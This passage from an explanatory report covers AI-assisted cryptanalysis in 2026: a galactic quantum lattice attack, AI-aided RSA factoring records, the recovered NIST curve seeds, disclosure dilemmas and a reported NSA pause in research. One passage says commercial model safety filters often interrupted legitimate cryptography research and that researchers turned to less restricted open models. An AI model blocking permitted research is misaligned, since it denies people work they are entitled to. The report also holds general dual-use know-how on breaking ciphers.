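CIRG found that, under assumptions that favour the attacker, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, points out that this number has 302 digits. Espitau says that PQShield's own evaluation was also well above 2^1000. PQShield sells post-quantum cryptography, so it has an interest in reassuring customers. But CIRG is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, and Anthropic's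 own analysis reached the same conclusion.

An attacker who wanted the key to one ML-KEM conversation could try every 256-bit value that the sender might have encrypted. That would take 2^256 encryptions, which is infeasible, but the new attack would take at least 2^744 times as much work. Computer scientists call such an algorithm galactic because its advantage appears only on inputs too large for anyone ever to use. Anthropic used the word in the title of the main paper.

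### Why raising k helps

The attack improves relative to earlier attacks as n grows and the rank k stays fixed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and increase k to reach higher security levels.

To illustrate with invented constants, suppose that for k = 2 the best earlier attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one takes 2^(16·(log2 n)²). At n = 256, the earlier attack takes 2^128 operations and the new one takes 2^1,024. At n = 1,024, they take 2^512 and 2^1,600, so the new attack's exponent has fallen from 8 times the earlier one's to about 3 times. The new attack overtakes the earlier one at an n of about 4,800, when both need roughly 2^2,400 operations. Since CIRG puts the real number of operations far above 2^1000, the real crossover probably comes at an even larger n.

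If n stays at 256 and k increases instead, the earlier attack's exponent grows roughly in proportion to k, because the lattice has kn dimensions. The new attack's exponent grows with poly(k), so the new attack never becomes as fast as the earlier one unless that polynomial grows unusually slowly.

This protection would disappear if someone found a version whose running time barely depended on the rank, because 256 is not a large number. Aaronson wrote his first reaction before the paper was out and added the point about rank afterwards. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes this update, in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the running time's dependence on rank.

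FN-DSA is more exposed because its stronger version raises n from 512 to 1,024 without changing the rank, which favours the attack. If the exponent follows (log2 n)², doubling n increases it by only 23%, while the exponent of an exponential attack would double. FN-DSA's security against the attack therefore depends entirely on the algorithm's large hidden factors. CIRG's published estimate doesn't cover FN-DSA. Ryan recommends reassessing the key strengths of all three schemes but stresses that the attack breaks none of them.

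### A separate attack for ordinary computers

The theoretical case for structured lattices also weakened somewhat in another way that autumn. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released the proof with a Lean version. The hypothesis concerns puzzles that involve setting n variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions all hold. It states that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with n. An attacker can write an LWE problem as a puzzle of this kind, so a faster method for solving the puzzles also gives an attack on LWE that needs no quantum computer.

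The gain is tiny, however. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, worked out one such attack with ChatGPT, which the paper lists as its author. It assumes a theorem from OpenAI's manuscripts. For a Ring-LWE secret made of zeros and ones, the attack takes time

2^(O(N/√log N)), with N = m·n·r,

where m is the number of samples used and r is the number of bits that the attacker keeps from each coefficient. If the errors have four possible values, one sample and r = 4 are enough. For n = 256, this makes N = 1,024. Taking the hidden constant to be 1, the exponent is 1,024/√10, or about 324. Trying every secret takes only 2^256 operations, so the attack is slower than brute force. It becomes faster only when n exceeds 16,384, and the true constant is much worse than 1. Smart describes the sizes at which the underlying method starts to work as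 astronomical, too large to name a point where the attack would beat conventional ones.

### Whether the attack will improve

Aaronson warned that "constants can be and very often are improved". CIRG also expects improvements in the near future, but leaves open whether they will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic tried to extend the method into a practical threat and concluded that it couldn't. But the company said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards, though it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

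Ordinary optimisation would not be enough to threaten ML-KEM, because making the attack a million times faster takes only 20 off an exponent of more than 1,000. Someone would need a new idea that shrinks the exponent itself to about an eighth of its size or less. The attack on HAWK showed that such ideas do turn up, but threatening ML-KEM would take a much larger improvement. A sudden break of ML-KEM by this route therefore looks unlikely, though nobody can put a reliable probability on it.

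Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that the cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT also expects no threat to today's encryption. Her view is compatible with Kobeissi's phrase "very significant", which refers to the theory rather than the keys in use.

### What users should do

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Breaking RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs, so an organisation that delayed out of fear for ML-KEM would keep using weaker cryptography. Adopters of the standards should choose the highest security level that each application can support. In ML-KEM that means k = 4, which also makes the new attack harder.

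CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Many systems pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which protects users if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. This pairing would not help against the new algorithm, because a quantum computer able to run it could also break the elliptic curve. CIRG therefore suggests partners with different mathematical foundations. It wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key schemes of diverse designs, even less efficient ones, and engineers to build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly. NIST has already picked one backup for ML-KEM, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

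Ryan advised organisations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys or ciphers is more dangerous than the attack. He told those still planning to adopt the standards to watch for guidance, which he expected to take weeks or months.

Part of that guidance came two days later, on 3 December, when NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said NIST and cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate earlier projections, given how quickly AI is improving the tools for analysing ciphers.

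## How the same capability helps attackers and defenders

Designers would check a new scheme with the same tools that are behind NIST's warning. Whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on which of three tasks it makes easier. Someone has to find an attack once, someone has to run it, usually again for every key, and users have to replace the broken scheme. AI has made finding attacks much easier and running them easier in some cases. It has done much less to speed up replacement.

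### What an attack costs

If finding an attack costs D and running it against one key costs R, then breaking N keys costs

D + N·R.

The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 to find, and it takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on one server. If the server rents for $5 an hour, each recovery costs about $18.50. Including the cost of finding the attack, the first key costs just over $100,000, but a thousand keys cost $118,500, or less than $119 each. When each recovery costs so little, the cost of finding the attack hardly matters to an attacker with many targets. Once someone publishes the attack, that cost falls to almost nothing for everyone else.

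Liu and colleagues also count what a team spends on models during the search as research expenditure, not as part of the complexity of the attack the search finds. They spent less than $1,000 on model time for thirteen results, an average of under $77 each, although the most computationally demanding attacks then needed a computer cluster.

| Case | Finding the attack | Running it | Replacing the scheme |
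| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK | About $100,000 | Hours for HAWK-256; still infeasible for the proposed sizes | Cheap, because nobody had deployed it |
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | About $100,000 | 2^105 chosen plaintexts, as before | Unnecessary |
| Thirteen Keccak and AES hashing results | Under $1,000 in total | From under a millisecond to about 2^49 operations | Unnecessary |
| RSA-260, an 862-bit number | No new attack | About $414,000 for one number | Takes years where short keys are still in use |

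The AES result took few resources to discover but is of little use to an attacker, because the attack still requires too much data to be practical, as it did in 2013.

These discovery costs leave out people's time, including the weeks spent checking the AES attack. They also come from successful searches. Nobody has published a comparable price for human work, and although HAWK had survived two years of expert review, much of that effort went into other questions about the scheme. The costs are still low enough to change who can do this research. A university group or a small criminal organisation could afford $1,000, and either could probably find $100,000 for an important target.

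### Factoring with old mathematics and new hardware

AI can also lower R without anyone discovering a new attack. In 1991, according to Scientific American, RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The largest one factored by 2020 was RSA-250, an 829-bit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the computation took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines. That record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days.

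All three cases used the number field sieve, which looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. A simpler related method can factor 1649. The first squares above 1649 are 41², 42² and 43², and subtracting 1649 from them gives 32, 115 and 200. None of these is a square, but 32 is 2^5 and 200 is 2^3 × 5^2, so their product is 6,400, which is 80². The squares of 41 × 43 and of 80 therefore leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves a remainder of 114, the attacker computes 114 − 80 = 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1649, and dividing 1649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97.

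Most of the work goes into sieving, the search for numbers like 32 and 200 that break up entirely into small primes. The attacker then uses linear algebra to choose a set of these numbers in which every prime appears an even number of times. The number field sieve applies the same idea to a more complicated number system. It begins by searching for a polynomial that keeps the numbers small.

Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, found the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's technical account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used CADO-NFS, the open-source program that set the 2020 record. Cognition's Devin agents helped move the program onto graphics processors (GPUs), tune its settings and organise the runs. The sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, and the resulting matrix had about 656 million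 rows.

The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, of which 3,813 went on sieving, 643 on the polynomial and 467 on the linear algebra. The main computation lasted about two weeks. Lu valued the GPU time at about $414,000 and estimated that sieving was roughly ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known earlier work. Lu stressed that the mathematics was not new.

Stephen Weis, one of the researchers behind the HAWK paper, went further on 19 September. His *RSA-896* (2026) gives the two factors of an 896-bit number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That much computing would cost about $925,000 at Lu's prices. But Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes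 that the GPUs were otherwise idle, so the actual cost was probably much lower.

These records don't put ordinary RSA keys within reach. The running time of the number field sieve grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The table applies this formula to longer keys, starting from Weis's 30 GPU-years.

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
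| 896 bits | 1 | 30, measured |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | About 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 | About 10^12 |

The formula is only a rough guide and ignores the memory that the linear algebra needs. It fits the two records fairly well, since it predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years. The figure for 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, matches the estimate on *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records and describes them as "faster engineering, not a math break". Another tenfold saving would make almost no difference at that size.

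Old 1,024-bit keys, however, are in real danger. At Lu's prices, 900 GPU-years would cost about $28 million, and an organisation with 10,000 suitable GPUs could finish in about a month. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and a way to cut the cost of forging signatures with them.

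The attacker has to repeat nearly all of this work for each key, so breaking a thousand keys would cost billions of dollars. This expense protects most owners of short keys for now, but not the owner of a key that signs software updates for millions of devices.

The records also help defenders. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the 2020 record, told SciTechDaily that researchers need regular records to keep their recommended key sizes up to date. Everyone can see a public record, whereas an intelligence agency that reached 1,024 bits in private would have good reason to keep quiet. But the records only help if people act on them, and organisations that still use 1,024-bit keys have already ignored advice to use at least 2,048 bits.

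### Why broken cryptography is hard to repair

A bug in a cryptographic library affects the programs that use it, and the library's developers can usually fix it with an update. A flaw in a primitive affects every correct implementation, so the owners of web servers, phones, bank cards and industrial controllers all have to replace the primitive at about the same time, although most of them have never chosen a cipher themselves.

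Replacing a scheme is slow because both ends of a connection need to support the new one before either can drop the old one. Some old keys are fixed in hardware that nobody can update remotely. The replacement also has to exist already. Liu and colleagues say that designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years, whereas a working attack spreads as fast as people can copy a program. AI can speed up parts of the job, such as writing and verifying new code, but it can't test a cipher against attacks that people will invent over the next ten years.

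Replacing a broken cipher also can't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. Cryptographers have mostly discussed this danger, known as "store now, decrypt later", as a risk from quantum computers. It applies equally to an attack that a language model might find, which could run on ordinary computers and come with much less warning.

Suppose that a hospital's records must stay secret for x years, that the hospital needs y years to replace its encryption, and that an attack will arrive in z years. Some recorded data will be exposed while it still matters if

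x + y > z.

If a hospital's messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), switching to new encryption takes 5 years (y), and a working attack is 8 years away (z), then an attacker who records what the hospital sends over the next five years will be able to read it while it is still sensitive. If the hospital could switch today, it would protect all its future messages, but an attacker might already hold recordings from the past two years that will still be sensitive when the attack arrives. Re-encrypting the hospital's own files doesn't change the attacker's copies. AI makes z smaller and harder to predict.

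The work needed to break each key matters here as well. If a server uses one long-term RSA key to protect every session, an attacker who breaks that key can decrypt all the recorded traffic. Modern protocols create a temporary key for each session, so the attacker has to repeat the work for each conversation. This protects well against an attack like factoring, which takes a great deal of work per key, but poorly against an attack that takes minutes.

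### The same flaw before and after adoption

HAWK shows how much it matters when an attack is found. NIST was still considering the scheme, so the designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it. If the agents had found the same attack five years after standardisation, users would have had to double their key sizes or move to another scheme, even though nobody could yet break a full-size key. If the attack had been as strong as the one on SIKE, criminals could have forged signatures or read traffic until users had replaced the scheme.

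Attackers also have little to gain from publishing. Someone who finds a flaw in a candidate scheme could keep quiet, wait for governments to adopt the scheme, and then exploit the flaw for years. Defenders benefit from early discovery only if the finder reports it. Anthropic reported a flaw in HAWK to its designers in June 2026, a month before the public announcement.

Searching ciphers more thoroughly before adoption makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret, because others are more likely to find the same flaw. Two teams, for example, independently found the property behind the new attacks on 7-round AES. Liu and colleagues argue that the best human analysts have concentrated on a few famous standards and given too little attention to many lesser ciphers, and that agents could review every candidate equally thoroughly. A routine search costing thousands of dollars would be a cheap precaution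 for a standard that billions of people might use.

Existing schemes don't get this benefit because they were reviewed before capable AI agents existed. When someone discovers a new weakness in one of them, defenders have to replace the scheme before attackers exploit the weakness.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

AI has also helped defenders by removing a reason to distrust a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. These curves are now among the most widely used in cryptography. Valsorda explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) and an earlier post that two of them, P-256 and P-384, appear in the certificates that secure much of the web. The designers made each curve by hashing a 160-bit number called a seed and using the output to set part of the curve's equation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying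 where they came from.

The hash was meant to stop anyone from choosing a curve first and working backwards to a seed. But it didn't prevent trial and error. If the NSA had known a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried a few million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve. Nobody had found such a weakness, but the suspicion was reasonable. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the agency did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

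The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. The colleague who reportedly wrote the code didn't remember the details either, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). In 2023, Valsorda offered a bounty for the missing phrases. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) predicted that finding them would be a "pretty devastating blow" to the theory of a malicious design.

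*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude in October 2026, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The employee didn't mention the popular theory that the seeds came from a joke, which may have helped, since people who believed it had spent their time guessing sentences. The seeds actually came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator of the period, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The program produced 20 bytes at a time, tried them as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable.

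Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduces the seeds, and paid the bounty. The Anthropic team gave the money to the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, and donating it tripled the bounty to $36,864.

The new explanation leaves far less room for cheating. A 160-bit seed has about 10^48 possible values, but the program could have started at only about 63 million different seconds in two years. Someone could still have chosen a starting time that gave one weak curve, but the program sometimes took several curves in a row from the same starting time. If one curve in a million were weak, two particular curves would both be weak for only one starting time in a trillion, and only about 63 million were available.

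About half of the seeds that should have been acceptable are missing from the published set, and Valsorda found no rule that explains why. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that the source of one other seed and of most of the curves' starting points is still unknown. A deliberate choice therefore remains possible, but there is no longer much reason to suspect one.

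The RSA and elliptic-curve cases both involved Anthropic staff using Claude on old public-key schemes, with opposite effects. The factoring work reduced the resources needed to attack short keys, while the seeds gave users a better reason to trust the curves they already had. But the seeds provide no evidence about whether the elliptic-curve logarithm problem is hard. Even an honestly chosen curve would fail if someone found a fast method that worked on all curves.

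### Whether enough hard problems will remain

Matthew Green's case for optimism begins with symmetric ciphers. Because these ciphers need no trapdoor, designers can deliberately combine simple steps until little usable structure remains, and Green doubts that more intelligence alone will break the result. Designers can also add rounds. Increasing AES from ten rounds to fourteen would take about 40% more computation, while each extra round can multiply the attacker's work enormously.

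Public-key schemes can't be messy in the same way, because the owner of the trapdoor needs some structure to use. Mathematicians have found only a few suitable problems, mainly factoring, elliptic-curve discrete logarithms, lattices and error-correcting codes. Green accepts that too few people have studied these problems to be certain that no good attacks exist. But Green thinks that if AI was going to become good at cryptanalysis, this was the best time for it, because organisations are already replacing their public-key cryptography in response to quantum computers and new schemes are still under review.

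Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, is more worried that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI could overturn. Replacing a broken scheme doesn't help if the new scheme's assumption fails too. The extreme case is what the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. AES-like ciphers and signatures built from hash functions would still work there, but two strangers could no longer agree on a secret over an open line the way browsers do today.

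Without today's public-key methods, two people who share no secret could still agree on a key, but only with weak security, using an idea Ralph Merkle had in the 1970s. Alice publishes 2^30 puzzles, each of which takes 2^30 steps to solve and contains a key and a random label. Bob solves one and announces its label. Alice knows which key goes with that label, but an eavesdropper has to solve half the puzzles on average, which takes 2^59 steps. That is too little work to stop a government, and the puzzles are far too much data to send for everyday browsing. Most people would instead depend on a company or state agency that shared a key with each of them and could read their messages.

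Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, takes a position between these two. He told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that people might remember the present transition as preparation for "post-AI cryptography" rather than for quantum computers. He expects "two years of pretty scary disclosures" followed by safer software, because he thinks models will eventually find all the old flaws. This is plausible for programming errors, which developers with good enough tools can fix faster than they add new ones, but less convincing for mathematical assumptions, because nobody can know when the last attack on a problem has been found.

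The evidence on symmetric ciphers favours Green, since no published AI result comes close to breaking full AES or SHA-3. The evidence on public-key cryptography is mixed. Agents badly weakened HAWK and found a theoretical weakness in structured lattices, but they reported no better attack on unstructured ones. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December support both arguments. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so the replacements arrived in time, as Green hoped. But decades of public study had missed these weaknesses, and Pimpale fears the same could be true of every other assumption.

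Minicrypt still looks unlikely in the near future because it would take separate breakthroughs against several unrelated problems. A more realistic danger is that one widely used scheme fails before its users finish replacing it. Green's argument about timing is little reassurance to anyone whose traffic an attacker has already stored.

### Who can use capable models first

The balance also depends on who has the models. An AI company with an unreleased model can search for flaws before outsiders have anything as strong, and can warn the people affected. That advantage disappears once similar models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them privately. Their developers then can't watch for misuse or withdraw access.

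Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that open models are necessary for defence. They extend Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that trust in a cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret. The AI models that evaluate ciphers should also be open to inspection, they say, or only a few institutions will be able to judge the ciphers everyone else relies on. They also found open models and services with fewer restrictions more reliable, because safety filters on commercial models often interrupted legitimate research partway through. Their experiments used versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

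Such filters slow down honest researchers as well as attackers, and they matter less as open models improve. In Fluri and colleagues' tests on schemes with known practical attacks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 but far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released less than a year earlier. On this evidence, open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones at breaking weak schemes. The gap may be wider for original research, which the benchmark measures less well.

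A lead of several months gives defenders enough time to examine a candidate standard, or to find a flaw in a deployed scheme and warn its users, but not to replace that scheme. Restricted access therefore helps defenders more with schemes that nobody has adopted yet than with schemes already built into millions of devices.

Large intelligence agencies may gain less than other attackers at first, because they already employ expert cryptanalysts and can pay for long searches. The biggest change is for groups that had computers but no such experts. They include criminals as well as universities, small companies and the designers of little-known ciphers, who can now test their own work before someone else does.

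## Disclosure, research limits and the replacement of vulnerable cryptography

An AI company that finds a weakness before anyone else has to decide whom to tell. Researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the developer, and the two agree on a date for publishing the details, often 90 days later. The developer uses the time to write a fix. The deadline puts pressure on developers because some would otherwise never fix the flaw, and criminals might find it on their own.

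The practice works well if the fix is small. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library, let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords, as the security expert Christopher Soghoian recalls in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version in April 2014, the day the bug became public. Server owners had to install it and replace any keys that might have leaked, but could keep using the same ciphers.

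If a flaw is in an algorithm's mathematics, no single developer can receive the report, and telling every company that uses the algorithm is almost the same as publishing the flaw. Replacing the algorithm also takes years, so most users would still be exposed when a 90-day disclosure deadline passed.

Such a flaw is also harder to keep secret, because just knowing that it exists helps an attacker find it. The agents that found the six-round Keccak collision had stopped trying, and resumed only after a researcher told them, falsely, that someone had already solved the problem. A true announcement could prompt other people's agents to keep searching too, and naming the algorithm would show them where to look.

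HAWK was an easy case for disclosure because nobody was using the scheme yet and one small team could withdraw it. Anthropic gave the designers a month's notice, which was enough.

### The events of late 2026

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found that year were in cryptography already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the US government and the leading AI companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

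The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when US agencies issued two notices. The NSA alone issued one of them, addressed to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include those that hold classified information. The NSA advised them to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It wrote in the same notice that the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computers, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

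In the other notice, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but judged that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA signed both notices, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) that the agencies couldn't agree on the danger. The two assessments are compatible. The more alarming one includes the threat from quantum computers and concerns systems with unusually valuable secrets, while the other rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Both would be consistent with an attack that was too expensive to use on more than a few targets, or with one that might become practical in several years. But readers couldn't tell which they faced, because neither notice named a company or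 an algorithm.

The NSA also published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance doesn't describe any of these methods as broken or weakened, and the NSA had never approved any of them for national security systems.

Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call for faster replacement the same day. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat. Bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures, fell sharply in price. The warning therefore caused financial losses, even though it contained no details and gave attackers little they could use.

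Soghoian objected that NIST's 3 December assurance about its post-quantum standards seemed to cover only Anthropic's published lattice papers and not the secret findings. OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December that the weaknesses didn't affect those standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also said that they had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

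### The reported pause

The companies did not mention a pause in research, although newspapers had already reported a request for one. The New York Times wrote on 3 December that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and had also asked the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

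Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources also said that the NSA was considering new rules that would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and make companies limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

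On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial doesn't settle the matter, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one kind of research and still say it wasn't slowing AI as a whole. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and "who sees what when". His remark suggests that OpenAI accepts government direction in this area but doesn't confirm a pause.

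| Claim | What was known by 8 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies confirm it |
| The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Both companies state it |
| Which algorithms are weak, and how much work an attack would take | Not public |
| The NSA asked companies to pause cryptography research | Several news outlets report it from unnamed sources, and the NSA disputes the reports |
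| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused | Reuters reports it from unnamed sources |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look at findings | Reuters reports it from unnamed sources |
| The NSA already knew of the weaknesses | Nobody outside the government can tell |

### The dispute over publication around 1980

The NSA had tried to influence open research on cryptography before. In 1977, one of its employees warned an engineering society, the IEEE, that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export laws. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent. It lifted the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, feared that academic papers could help other countries protect their messages or reveal how the agency read them. He wanted legal power to control such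 papers, and he asked universities to discuss the issue with him.

In 1980, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Davida and the NSA's top lawyer were members, as was Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. In 1981, the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or for a paper to be withheld, and a committee would advise on disputes, but the author would make the final decision. Davida dissented, arguing that any restraint would harm research that businesses and private citizens needed.

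The system kept very little research from being published. The agency seldom objected to the papers it received, and some researchers never took part. The agency also had no authority over researchers in other countries, and open research grew quickly during the 1980s.

Secrets lasted longer when only a few people knew them and all agreed to keep quiet. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a version of RSA in 1973, four years before Rivest and his colleagues invented it independently. At IBM, the designers of DES, the US encryption standard before AES, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered it and published it in 1990.

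The reported 2026 plans are much more restrictive than the 1981 system. Under that system, the NSA asked to see finished papers, whereas it has now reportedly asked companies to stop the research itself. Restrictions would also be easier to organise now, because the NSA has to persuade three companies instead of hundreds of academics, and those companies have other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Geo News reports that mandatory clearances would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

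### Whether restrictions would hold

Any restriction in the United States will protect the public only until someone elsewhere makes the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A lag in general ability doesn't reliably predict when a rival will find a particular attack, which also depends on luck and how hard the rival looks. But OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses within a few months while testing new models, so one company's talent or luck can't explain such discoveries. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

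Withholding the method of an attack still seems sensible. It hardly hinders defenders, because a bank can replace an algorithm without knowing how the attack works. Even a few months of secrecy give users a head start. Secrecy becomes harmful if it leaves people unsure whether they need to act, so it matters that the companies and agencies have said clearly what to move to.

Safeguards on commercial models are useful against criminals who have no better tool, but they don't affect foreign laboratories or anyone running an open-weight model privately.

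The best argument for limiting research to small teams is that there are fewer ways to steal the work when fewer people have access to it. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption.

Small teams do not prevent independent discovery, however. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would simply carry out the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The cases of Cocks and IBM show that he overstated this, since governments and their partners have kept important ideas secret for years. But very few people outside intelligence agencies worked on cryptography in the 1970s, whereas companies in several countries now have models that can search for attacks.

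A pause also uses up time. By early December, the reported pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, or about two thirds of a 90-day lead. Requiring clearances would make it harder to get results checked, because many of the best cryptographers are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some of them might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security.

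Giving the NSA a first look raises a different problem, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It could use a new attack for years before anyone else learned of it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions, since the whole economy bears the cost if a secret weakness leads to a rushed replacement.

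Goldwasser supports the caution about disclosure but not the limits on research. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that they may need time to prepare before a dangerous finding becomes public. But she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research mainly delays the defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI approvingly cited this argument in their statement, which suggests they disagree somewhat with the government.

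Of these positions, Goldwasser's depends least on foreign rivals failing to make the same discoveries. Its weakness is that continued research would produce more dangerous secrets, which someone would have to guard until users had replaced the affected algorithms. She doesn't explain how long the secrecy should last or who should decide.

The case for continuing research is strongest for the new standards. If ML-KEM had a serious flaw, organisations would need to know before they installed it in millions of devices. Defenders gain less from research on the older public-key algorithms, because they are already advised to replace them, and another attack would only make that more urgent. A pause limited to those algorithms might therefore be justified for a while. A general pause, which Reuters' sources describe, would also stop research on the new standards, which defenders need most.

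### Finding and replacing old cryptography

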